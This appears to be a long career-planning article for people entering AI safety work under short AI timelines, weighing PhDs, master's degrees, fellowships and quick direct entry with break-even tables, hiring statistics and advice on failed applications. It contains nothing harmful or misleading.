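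### What AI reaches first

Within AI risk work, each job involves some skills that keep their value as AI automates work and some that don't. The table combines evidence from AI companies with Todd's expectations for government, operations and communications.

| Field | AI takes over first | People probably keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Writing experiment code, reproducing results, launching training runs | Choosing problems, judging whether to trust a result |
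| Policy | Research briefs, routine analysis, administration | Knowing whom to persuade, taking responsibility for decisions |
| Organisation building | Routine administration | Hiring, managing people, setting direction |
| Communications | Producing large amounts of text and images | Deciding what to say, keeping an audience's trust |

Research is likely to change fastest because researchers work on computers, machines can check many of their results, and AI companies want to automate research more than anything else. In the meantime, researchers also have the most to gain from AI agents, so someone who is already good may have a few exceptionally productive years. A beginner who needs three years to become good may miss that period.

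Government will probably change more slowly, because it faces little competition, adopts tools late, and answers to citizens who want humans to make the decisions. That preference may be weaker than it sounds. Todd notes that most couples would like live musicians at their wedding but use recordings because they are much cheaper. Policy skills can also lose value for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election that removes all of a person's contacts from government.

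Organisation building falls between the two. Todd expects operations teams to shrink but people to found more organisations, so demand could rise or fall, though it is high for now. In an unpublished 80,000 Hours survey of over 20 AI safety organisations in September 2025, the most sought-after skills were those of operations staff, communications leads and research managers. Two of those three groups spend most of their time on work in the table's right-hand column.

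Experienced people do most of that work. This is awkward for a newcomer, who usually starts with the tasks in the middle column and learns judgement from them. She needs a place that lets her make some decisions early on. If the fellowship lets her choose a question, design the experiments and defend the results, while agents write most of the code, she may gain more lasting skills in six months than in two years of coding to someone else's plan. She should also ask the supervisor offering her the PhD whether she could do the same there.

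## Deciding on a PhD or another long degree

A PhD takes the longest of the options people commonly consider before working on AI risk. It lasts three to seven years depending on the country, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an EA Forum post by someone who started one in Germany and quit. Applying adds most of a year, because many machine learning departments close applications in mid-December for the following autumn. Someone who applies this December would finish between 2030 and 2034. The graduate expects to finish in 2032.

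### A research job or a delay

The calculations above already use a lower break-even gain to account for Lawsen's claim that a PhD is more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, he also argued that some careers require or nearly require a doctorate. Someone who skips the degree ends up in a different career rather than entering the same one six years sooner, and that career may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

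He thought personal fit mattered more than timelines because students and programmes differ so much. Some supervisors direct their students closely and others leave them alone, and the number of classes varies. He also thought many people shouldn't do a PhD regardless of timelines, because it can be extremely hard emotionally as well as intellectually.

His own cautions matter more now than in 2023. If AGI arrives soon, it will probably come from larger versions of today's best systems, which are harder to work on in a university than in a company. A student may also be unable to find a way to work on safety, and a PhD done purely to build skills looks worse as timelines shorten. For the many careers that don't require a doctorate, he thought starting a PhD before checking whether direct entry was possible looked like a mistake.

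Cook replied that shorter timelines should raise the standard of fit for starting a PhD, which is consistent with the break-even formula. Suppose a student does half as much useful work during a five-year PhD as she would in a job. To break even at a hazard of 0.05, the PhD must make her later work 14 percent more productive, and at 0.2 it must make it 86 percent more productive. A reasonably suitable candidate might expect a gain of 14 percent, but a gain of 86 percent over someone who has spent the same five years in the field would take an unusually good match between student and supervisor. Cook wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should be doing PhDs. Lawsen doubted that such planning allocates people well, but an applicant can apply the higher standard to herself without it.

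### Training people to lead research

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, argues for the degree based on what it teaches. The opinion is mainly Adam Gleave's. He enjoyed his own PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. He thinks AI safety has too few *research leads*, people who generate research ideas, filter them, and decide how to respond to the results. He thinks a PhD is usually the best way to become one, but not the best preparation for most other jobs. People learn to run experiments sooner as research engineers on a great team than as PhD students, and a PhD is of little use in communications or operations.

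Gleave explains that a mentor can give feedback faster than experiments do. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so a person working alone might test only ten in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising, and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback every week and gradually learns to predict what several good researchers would think. When her judgement starts to differ from her supervisor's, she is on her way to leading research.

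Independent researchers usually have no such mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. Employees tend to have managers but less freedom. Companies often set research priorities from the top, and safety nonprofits often have a fixed agenda and fairly junior staff. An engineer may therefore get very good at carrying out other people's ideas without testing her own.

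He adds that most research leads in industry seem to have PhDs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because today's leads chose their training years ago, when there were fewer other ways into AI safety. There are also prominent exceptions. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mentions that the people who lead interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

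Employers do report the shortage Gleave describes. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and heard that organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Technical teams mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing programme. But most of these teams expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the experiments. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS itself runs a training programme. If they are right, demand for research leads will rise long before 2032, and the graduate would be relying on that demand to last.

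Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years. That makes the route unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is likely within ten, since about five would remain. A reader objected that "within" ten years could also mean next year. But as in the earlier calculations, an uncertain deadline lowers the threshold for a PhD to be worthwhile. With a constant hazard and an even chance of AI within ten years, the PhD has to multiply later impact by about 1.4, compared with 2 if AI arrives in exactly ten years.

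Another critic thought many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, so almost any other job would prepare someone better than working under a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors but rejected the conclusion. He argued that even an ordinary programme trains students to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs and report confidence intervals. He often found these practices missing from safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring. He also knew plenty of good researchers whose supervisors had been poor in some way, though he acknowledged that PhD programmes may simply have selected able people.

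### The case against

The writer who quit in Germany thinks a weekly meeting with a supervisor provides too little feedback. The supervisor may not know the student's topic well, and months or years can pass before the student learns whether a project worked. A company or nonprofit usually offers more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from. Still, the writer agrees with Gleave that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution.

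Academic papers also often have no practical effect. Staff at an AI company hear about urgent safety problems as they arise and can use a solution immediately, whereas academics may spend years on a problem because it looked publishable. Gleave and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, so students have to learn that through internships, safety workshops or a reading group.

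Lawsen's examples, Turner's thesis and Burns's paper, show that students can publish useful safety research during the degree, but not how often they do. The claim that most papers have no effect is also only an impression. The graduate can get better evidence about her own offer by looking up what the supervisor's last few students published in their first two years. If most of it was safety research that other people used, she can expect to do a good deal of direct work as a student.

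Limited access to AI models and computing power restricts some research topics much more than others. University researchers can't usually inspect the internals of the most advanced commercial models or pay for very large training runs. They can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a bigger budget then has to be interested enough to try it at scale. In the discussion under *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the writer called this a "medium-sized deal". Interpretability, benchmarks, theory and attempts to make models misbehave need less computing power, and universities can afford small fine-tuning runs. Even so, the writer regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. MATS reports that only the leading companies can study how to build safety measures into their products without making those products worse at coding or following instructions.

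The writer also found the PhD bad for their mental health. Students often work alone on hard problems, and reviewers may reject a paper repeatedly for poor reasons. Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but suspects that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits do no better. He attributes much of the strain to open-ended research itself. He advises trying a thesis or a short research assistantship first, and asking current students what the programme is like.

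The policy writer objects to a six-year PhD because the next one to four years may be the critical ones. That is hard to dispute for a degree that yields nothing until the end, but the objection is much weaker for a student who would publish safety research in her second year.

In his talk *Advice for a (young) investigator*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar complaint about people who don't act on their own forecasts. He gave the example of someone who expects AGI in three years but plans to finish a PhD in two, take a postdoc and then apply for faculty jobs. He told his audience to plan as if they had two to five years left to contribute intellectually. He also advised them to prefer projects that take less time than AI needs to improve substantially, since for longer projects it is better to wait and use a newer model. This counts against a thesis planned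 five years ahead, but not against a PhD made up of several short projects. He advised people who stay in academia to do work that is possible only there.

### Whether employers ask for a doctorate

About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, and about half had no machine learning experience before joining, according to its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. Some never went to college. A PhD therefore isn't required, but too many of the staff have one for the degree to be irrelevant. These figures cover all technical staff and may differ for safety teams.

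Some job advertisements also don't require a PhD. For its alignment science team, Anthropic looked for substantial engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety. For a role developing new models, Anthropic did list an advanced degree among the qualifications, but a master's was enough. MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement lists a PhD or similar research experience as one of six backgrounds that might make a strong applicant.

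Employers care more about evidence that someone can do the work than about credentials. The people MATS interviewed gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, and ranked both above publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A PhD is therefore worth more to the graduate if safety researchers know and trust the supervisor than if the supervisor is an equally good scientist they don't know.

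*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running safety organisations. Several said that one to three years building a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship, can be enough to get hired. They excluded technical research roles, for which a PhD is most useful. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was plenty.

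A few jobs do depend on having a PhD. Professors need one, and some employers reserve the title of research scientist for PhD holders, though people without the degree may do the same work. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that government agencies also tend to rely on credentials because they find technical ability hard to judge. One independent researcher who had skipped a PhD, partly because industry paid better, found it harder to meet academics and learn rigorous methods, and worried that lower prestige might be an obstacle later.

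Entering AI safety without a doctorate is also competitive. In summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places, or about 18 applicants per place. Some tangible research output is practically a requirement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, though fellows vary a lot in age and formal credentials. MATS reported that 48 percent of the 63 people on its winter 2023–24 programme were pursuing a degree and 10 percent already had a PhD. The graduate might therefore be able to do a fellowship during a doctorate if she can't do one before it.

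### Keeping the option to leave

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written by a junior safety researcher in late 2024, argues that people with no firm plans should apply even if they are unsure about doing a PhD. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work, three references and a fee of around $80 per university. It gives applicants the possibility of a place nearly a year later, and they can decide then whether to take it. The researcher had applied while unsure, received several good offers and became keener on doing a PhD over the following year, but had not ruled out turning them all down.

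Applying takes little effort only for people who already have research to show. Good programmes are very competitive, and one reader estimated that the UK's doctoral training centres accept around 10 percent of applicants. Another reader noted that a degree in the United States is one of the easiest ways for someone from abroad to get long-term permission to work there.

A student can also leave after starting if a better job appears or the research goes badly. As Lawsen pointed out, the option to leave helps less if her timelines shorten because AGI has already arrived. Leaving may upset the supervisor and make other professors warier of students who care about safety. Many students find leaving hard because it feels like failing or letting people down. Before starting, the German student set a time to reconsider. When it came, the student was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced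 that the work mattered, and left.

The option to leave a PhD early is worth less than it first appears because the benefits of a PhD come late. Gleave advises students to spend the first year or two on other people's projects before starting their own, so someone who leaves after two years misses most of the training in choosing research ideas and has no doctorate. An engineering job might have taught them more in that time.

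Whether a student should stay depends on how much finishing would add compared with leaving for direct work now, not on the years already spent. The table is based on the constant-hazard formula and the assumption that a student does half as much useful work as she would in a job.

| Years left in the PhD | Gain needed at h = 0.1 | At h = 0.2 | At h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 86% | 559% |
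| 3 | 17% | 41% | 174% |
| 2 | 11% | 25% | 86% |
| 1 | 5% | 11% | 32% |

At a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, the median timeline is about 17 months, close to the shortest forecasts. Even then, a student in her last year might reasonably finish if the job she wants requires the degree. The thresholds are probably a little high for late-stage students, who tend to do more useful research than beginners.

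Employers sometimes tempt students away with money. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026) describes a University of Chicago student with no professional experience who left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. The head of the computer science department saw no reason to keep students who could already get the job they wanted. By the same reasoning, a student could leave for the safety job they had hoped the doctorate would lead to, but a high salary for unrelated work isn't by itself a good reason to leave.

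### College and master's degrees

In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a 2025 EA Forum discussion, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 was considering dropping out. The student feared a crowded job market and couldn't get a PhD before 2031. One person who replied had spent several years on a PhD that AI might soon be able to do, but still strongly advised against leaving college without an excellent alternative. As AI improves everyone's performance on work tests, employers may find applicants harder to tell apart and pay more attention to degrees.

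Nobody seems to have tested that prediction, but the earnings figures give a rough idea of what finishing is worth. Caplan estimated that each of the first three years of college raises earnings by about 6 percent, and the last year by 30 percent. The table compounds these gains over the years a student has left and compares the result with the gain needed if the student does no direct work during that time.

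| Years of college left | Gain in pay from finishing | Gain needed at h = 0.1 | At h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 49% | 123% |
| 3 | 46% | 35% | 82% |
| 2 | 38% | 22% | 49% |
| 1 | 30% | 11% | 22% |

At a hazard of 0.1, finishing is worth it at every stage. At 0.2, it is worth it only near the end. The student in the discussion, who now has about a year and a half left, is almost exactly at break-even. Pay is a poor measure of impact, so the table can't settle a close case. It also applies only if the student would start direct work on leaving. Someone who drops out and spends a year looking for a job gives up the degree without gaining any time.

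A one-year master's in machine learning has to meet the same threshold as the last year of college, and a two-year programme has to meet about twice that threshold. A master's thesis also lets someone find out fairly quickly whether they like research, though a PhD is longer and may involve a different topic and supervisor.

A master's degree can also lead straight to a job. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam planned on a four-to-five-year PhD until recent AI progress shortened their median estimate for human-level AI to 15 years. The student then asked whether they would be more valuable as an engineer in one year than as a researcher in five or six. That is the right comparison, and it favours engineering more when the median is only a few years away.

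### When to start, continue or leave

A PhD is worth starting as training if someone wants to lead research or become a professor, puts substantial weight on a planning horizon of ten years or more, and has a supervisor who is a good mentor. Gleave and colleagues would also ask how interested the supervisor is in AI safety and how freely students choose their projects. Applicants should be wary of professors hiring for a project already fixed by a grant. They should also apply for direct work before or while applying for PhDs, because an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a weak department where nobody works on safety.

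Someone who expects her horizon to end before 2030 can still have a reason to accept a PhD place if she has no comparable job offer, because a PhD can fund several years of safety research and provide a mentor and colleagues. She should judge the place by what she could publish in the first two years and give the diploma almost no weight. If she couldn't work on safety there in that time, she should turn it down.

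Someone already enrolled should usually finish if a year or less remains, unless an urgent job can't be postponed. With more than a year left, a good reason to leave is an offer of the work the degree was supposed to lead to. Another is that both the research and the student are doing badly, as in the German student's review.

A master's makes sense when it lasts about a year and either qualifies the student for a particular job or includes a thesis on a safety problem. College students who are close to graduating should normally finish. Those with two or more years left should leave only for a definite offer of work that they couldn't do alongside their studies or put off until a summer. Before leaving, they should ask whether the college would let them return.

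Several of these choices are less final than they look. The graduate could ask her university to hold the PhD place for a year while she does the fellowship. Gleave and the writer who quit in Germany both think time in a job or research programme can be useful before a PhD. But Gleave warns that moving from an industry salary to a student stipend feels like a massive pay cut, so it would help anyone who tries industry first to keep their spending low.

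## Entering AI risk work within months

Someone who turns down a long degree, or has a year free before one starts, can try to enter the field directly. Matt Beard, who worked for Canadian legislators before he became an adviser at 80,000 Hours, has written a guide to doing this quickly. He thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can make the move within three months. Todd recommends Beard's advice and gave Qureshi a very similar list of steps.

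Three months of preparation delays later work only slightly on almost any timeline. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, it has to make that work only about 5 percent more productive to be worthwhile. It is harder to tell whether the preparation will lead to a job.

### The steps

Reading comes first, because employers turn down otherwise strong candidates who can't discuss the problems their organisation works on. 80,000 Hours recommends spending 20 to 200 hours on reading and meeting people, which is half a week to five weeks of full-time work. Beard estimates that the essential reading takes a couple of dozen hours, or about seven weeks at half an hour a day. By then a newcomer should have tentative views on how fast AI will improve, which problems are most urgent, and which organisations have a sensible plan.

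His test is a half-hour conversation at a conference. If the other person comes away thinking the newcomer understands the main problems and a few possible solutions, the reading has worked. Someone who still can't do this after 100 hours would probably gain more from arguing with people than from further reading.

In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations were asked how newcomers should build their skills. They most often named the courses run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS, and fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal. BlueDot's courses are free, while the fellowships are competitive and usually involve a mentor. A course has failed if the student finishes it with no work to show an employer and no contacts who would answer their emails.

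Small projects help a newcomer choose a type of work. Beard suggests projects that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as a blog post about a think tank's report, a page of useful data or a small event. Someone who dreads spending a second weekend on the work can try another type, having lost little time.

The next step, which Todd stresses most, is to ask people at the organisations she wants to join how her skills might help, and what she could do in three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. Beard thinks half an hour with someone in the field can teach more than a month of studying alone. But the answers can also be useless. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side, describes a product manager who was told to build something to show initiative,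 though nobody could say what sort of project would count. A narrower question may work better, such as "Which requirement in this job advertisement would I fail to meet?"

Location affects how many of these conversations happen. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job should move to the San Francisco Bay Area. He also recalled that many people did so in the summer of 2022 and very few got jobs. He thinks a three-month programme there or in London provides much of the benefit of living there.

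The portfolio project is a larger piece of work that proves she has the skill. A hiring manager quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* has 500 applications to read and moves on if nothing catches their attention. Beard says that a published response to an organisation's paper won't get anyone a job, but that the organisation will notice it. 80,000 Hours recently hired someone after he built a website that matches candidates with AI safety jobs. If she sends her project to five people who work on the topic and none has anything to say about it, she should probably pick a different one.

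Policy is a partial exception. Beard advises would-be legislative staff to be careful about what they publish, since their careers depend on a small circle of people who trust and will vouch for them.

The last step is to apply for jobs. Beard suggests sending about a quarter of applications to dream jobs, half to the jobs that fit best, and the rest to safer jobs outside AI safety where the applicant could spend a year learning a useful skill. Applicants should start before they feel ready, because three months may be enough to become a good applicant, but hiring can take longer than that. One senior professional in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

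### People who moved quickly

The best-known example is Daniel Ziegler, who joined OpenAI's safety team after six weeks of study. He could already code, a skill employers wanted anyway, and he used the six weeks to add machine learning. He published his practice projects so that an employer could check them. 80,000 Hours estimates that this accelerated his career by at least several years. The field was much smaller then, with only a few dozen people working in it full time in 2017, so he probably faced less competition when he emailed Dario Amodei.

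Rashida Polk's move from nursing to technology policy took longer, though still under two years. She focused on pandemics, where a nurse's experience is directly useful. Her case is good evidence that a mid-career professional can enter policy through a fellowship without another degree, but little evidence about whether someone can enter AI policy in three months.

A policy writer claimed in August that newcomers can become leading experts on a narrow topic within a year, but gave no names or numbers. Even if the claim is right, newcomers may not find anyone to pay for their expertise, and a narrow topic can lose its importance as quickly as it gained it.

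*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is closer to what Beard describes. Its writer got an operations job at an AI policy organisation within three months, helped by community contacts and volunteer work. It was the hardest job the writer had ever done. The job had ended by the time of the post, and the writer was looking for a new project.

All four are successes that somebody chose to publish. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a fifth, in which the job-seeker found a job after about 16 months and 50 rejections. In 2024 they looked at nearly 120 opportunities and applied for 24 jobs. In the first four months of 2025 they applied for 27 more, did seven work tests and had eight interviews with five organisations. If they had done nothing else useful during that time, the search would count as a detour. At a hazard of 0.2, it would have to raise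 later impact by about 31 percent, six times the increase the three-month plan would need.

People who give up rarely write about it, but seven of the professionals interviewed described reaching a point where they could no longer justify the effort. The interviews probably overrepresent people who struggled, since most interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about problems with hiring. Neither the written accounts nor the interviews can be used to estimate a success rate.

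### Applicants, places and jobs

The nearest thing to a success rate comes from BlueDot Impact. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them, about one in seven, now work full time in AI safety. BlueDot has advertised a higher figure, that 25 percent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Both figures could be right, because not everyone who starts a course finishes it and "impactful" covers more jobs than "AI safety".

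Neither figure measures the course's effect, because many of the thousand would have entered the field anyway and some may have worked in it already. As a cautious illustration, 80,000 Hours supposes that taking the course made each of them 10 percent more likely to join, which comes to nearly 100 extra careers. On that assumption, about one participant in 70 joined the field because of the course. It is still a good use of a few weeks, but the graduate shouldn't expect it to get her a job.

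The count of 1,000 BlueDot alumni also seems inconsistent with the estimate that AI safety organisations employed about 1,100 people in 2025. The alumni can hardly make up most of the field, so the count must include jobs that the estimate leaves out, such as posts in government or in companies that also do other work.

Fellowships are much harder to get into. MATS accepted about one in 18 applicants this summer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3 percent, based on its author's unpublished research. Someone with a 3 percent chance at each fellowship would need about 23 independent applications to have an even chance of at least one place. But applications aren't independent, because a strong or weak record affects all of them, so a few people get several offers and many get none.

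Even so, the programmes are large relative to the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If the safety organisations that employed 1,100 people in 2025 kept growing by 40 percent a year, they would add about 440 jobs, or roughly one for every five fellows. Most fellows therefore can't be moving directly into new posts at these organisations. Some join AI companies, universities or governments, others can replace departing staff, and some are students who don't want a job yet.

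Few of those posts suit beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), a small personal project, examined 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6 percent, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title included a word like "junior" or "fellow", or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. This small, one-day sample misses jobs that organisations fill through people they know, which probably favour insiders even more.

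The graduate's fellowship offer therefore looks better than it did at the start. She has already passed a selection process that most applicants fail, and she might not pass it again next year. But she would still have to compete for a job when the six months end.

### Where the shortages are

Employers keep saying that they can't find enough people, and jobs stay open for months, even though some openings attract plenty of candidates. One organisation in the *New talent* interviews received 670 applications for a single job running special projects, and another regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately.

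This is partly because employers want people who need little supervision. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that hiring managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Several years of experience or a few impressive projects can prove this, but most of the 670 applicants presumably had neither.

Employers' caution explains some of the rest. Several professionals in the *New talent* interviews described organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. This is a strange policy for anyone who expects automated AI R&D within a few years, since a six-month vacancy could take up a tenth of a five-year horizon. But a bad hire in a team of eight can do more harm than the vacancy, so the caution isn't always a mistake.

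Mentors are scarce in a similar way. Organisations lack senior staff who can supervise a junior colleague every week for years, but part-time mentors are available. Kidd calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, yet 275 people applied to mentor for one MATS summer programme, and MATS rejected about 80 percent of them. He thinks at least 100 of the rejected applicants were good enough, and he passes their names to other programmes. Many fellowships also have unfilled places, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

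MATS also picks the people it expects to become research leads soonest, even if others would learn more from the programme, because its fellows can then mentor the next group. A rejection may therefore mean only that another applicant was closer to becoming a research lead.

Non-research roles have fewer training places and fewer trained people competing for them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that only about 300 people will complete non-research fellowships in 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it. Todd told Qureshi that METR has around 30 projects it considers potentially valuable and enough staff to start one or two a quarter.

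The entry requirements vary a good deal by type of work.

| Work | What gets a newcomer in | What employers lack |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Doing well in a work trial, and knowing the field | Experienced managers who understand AI safety |
| Communications | Published writing or videos | People who can explain the risks to a wide audience |
| Policy | One to three years in any policy job, or a fellowship | People with both policy experience and knowledge of AI |
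| Engineering | Strong software engineering | Engineers who can make design decisions without supervision |
| Research leadership | Several years of supervised research, often a PhD | Nearly everyone at this level |

Engineering is the quickest route for people who already have the skill. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* tells strong software engineers to apply for research jobs immediately, even if they have no background in machine learning. For people who want to lead research, it points to a place on one of the ten best machine learning PhD programmes, and a three-month plan can't substitute for that.

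Operations is harder to enter than it looks. Operations managers have no papers or code to show, as *Scaling organisations making AI go well (Career review)* notes, and the best candidates are often too far into their careers to have time for courses and conferences, so employers rely on work trials. One organisation's experience is encouraging for beginners who can get as far as a trial. It found that candidates with impressive operations experience did poorly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well because they set priorities and used their own judgement.

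Writers can enter the field through the Tarbell Fellowship, which teaches the basics of AI journalism and pays a stipend while fellows work in professional newsrooms. Unlike most training programmes, it increases the number of jobs as well as the number of applicants.

The graduate might also consider *fieldbuilding*, which is recruiting, training and supporting other people in AI safety. She could help run a fellowship like the one she has been offered. The competition is weaker, and she would meet a lot of people quickly. 80,000 Hours warns that the experience counts for less outside AI safety, and that moving from research or policy into fieldbuilding is easier than the reverse. If AGI turned out to be 20 years away, she might regret having no technical work to show from her twenties.

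### Whether everyone should apply

Telling everyone to apply now mostly produces rejections. If 500 people apply for one job, 499 will be rejected, however good they are. *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimates that at four hours each, the applications would take 2,000 hours. Even if 90 percent were careless or written by AI, the serious ones that failed would still take about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work.

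A larger pool of applicants may still help the employer, even though it creates no new jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best, so more applicants can lead to a better hire. This is a good reason for an advisory organisation to encourage applications, but a weaker reason for any particular person to apply, since applicants bear the burden and the employer gets most of the benefit.

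The usual reply is that applying is a quick way to test one's fit. An employer who knows the work looks at what someone can do, often sets a realistic task, and sometimes pays for it. The job-seeker with 50 rejections earned $1,510 for 27 hours of work tests, about $56 an hour. Applying for a job takes much less time than starting a PhD to find out whether one likes research. But 51 applications at four hours each would take about 200 hours, as long as the most thorough version of the reading.

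The test is also noisy. *Experiences and learnings from both sides* points out that even one of the five best candidates for a job is more likely to be rejected than to get an offer, and that a company decides after only three to ten hours of interviews. Suppose a qualified person has a 20 percent chance of an offer each time and an unqualified person has a 1 percent chance. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that she is qualified should lower that to 45 percent after one rejection, 26 percent after five, and 11 percent after ten. These figures are invented, but they suggest that she should read almost nothing into one rejection and a lot into ten, provided she chose well which jobs to apply for.

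Applying for jobs only partly reveals which skills a candidate lacks. Seven people in the *New talent* interviews complained about feedback, and many candidates hear little or nothing about why they failed. Hiring managers spend between 30 seconds and five minutes on each application at the first stage, so someone rejected then learns about their application but hardly anything about their ability. Some employers also ask about events and programmes to screen for familiarity with the AI safety community, and may reject capable outsiders who lack it.

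The advice to apply now is right for someone who could plausibly do the job within a few weeks of starting. Applying widely makes sense for an experienced engineer, manager or policy adviser, because a failed round takes only a few evenings. A beginner with no relevant work to show can learn what employers ask for from a handful of applications, and forty more would mostly bring the same result.

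### After a failed round

The stage at which applications fail is the best substitute for feedback.

| Where most applications stop | Likely problem | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test or interview | The application shows too little relevant work, or nobody knows the applicant | One public project and several conversations, then apply again |
| At the work test | The skill itself | Practise similar tasks with feedback, or take a job that teaches them |
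| At early interviews | Weak knowledge of AI safety or of the organisation | More reading and discussion, and practice interviews |
| In the final round, more than once | Strong competition and bad luck | Keep applying, and ask the employers who else is hiring |

In *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, a job-seeker recounts treating each stage of the hiring process as evidence about fit and becoming more confident as the interviews went on. That was reasonable for someone who kept reaching work tests. Someone who is getting no interviews should change something long before sending 50 applications.

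People who reach the work tests and fail them usually need practice they can't get by applying. Beard recommends spending about a year in a job outside AI safety, such as one in software engineering, communications or a legislator's office. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 6 to 18 months for a step like this when nothing better is available. The person can then return to the same employers with evidence that they have fixed the problem. Someone who mainly lacks a mentor could try a remote, part-time programme such as SPAR, which pairs newcomers with researchers.

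It helps to decide how many months and how much money to spend on another round before starting it. At least three of the professionals in the *New talent* interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move while supporting families. Most people can read, build a project and send ten applications without quitting their jobs. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* offers money to those who need to do it full time, based on a one- or two-page proposal. BlueDot asks for a plan full of conversations, short projects and applications, and rules out "six months alone with a laptop".

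## How early entry and long preparation go wrong

Taking a position in AI safety or a place on a good course can still turn out to be the wrong choice. People who enter early may move between short posts and learn little, while those who train for years may keep adding qualifications and never apply for a job. Each step looks reasonable at the time, so people notice the problem sooner if they know the signs.

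### Early entry

A fellowship often leads to another temporary position. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 EA Forum post, gave figures on what fellows do next. Five months after 18 MATS fellows had finished their extensions, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Of 647 people who had completed AI safety or governance fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. The commenter compared this to being a postdoc, the temporary research job many scientists take after a doctorate. But postdocs usually have funding for a year or more at a time, while many fellows have it for only a few months.

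A second fellowship can be a good step if it comes with a better mentor. The bad outcome is three years on stipends with no regular manager, few savings, and work that only people in AI safety would recognise. Fieldbuilders face a milder version of this problem. 80,000 Hours warns that they may get less training from experienced colleagues, because the area has few managers, and may leave with little visible work for a portfolio.

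People find it hard to recognise that they are in a weak role because their results are usually acceptable. Lawsen's list of common mistakes includes "not trying hard enough to fail", which means avoiding any test that could give a clear result. Rodriguez gave herself as an example in the full interview with 80,000 Hours. As a researcher at Rethink Priorities, she kept early drafts from her colleagues and put off publishing so that nobody could tell her the work was bad. The job went fairly well, but she couldn't tell whether she would have been much better at something else. Lawsen's standard for staying in a role is doing very well at it and enjoying it. He wants some of the evidence to come from colleagues, since some people never feel they are doing well.

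Six months into a job, the graduate could ask herself when someone whose judgement she trusts last told her exactly what was wrong with a piece of her work. If she can't remember, she is probably in the wrong job, however important the organisation's mission is.

Friends can make it harder to leave. Rodriguez wanted her peers to see that she was doing good now, and a job that only built career capital wouldn't have shown them that. Lawsen replied that for someone with altruistic friends, an ordinary prestigious internship may be the braver choice, because they would have to explain it to those friends. The desire for prestige, which people usually associate with long preparation, can also push someone into direct work too early.

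### Burnout

The best recent evidence on strain is a survey that Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, discussed with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare or building the effective altruism community, and most were aged 25 to 45.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
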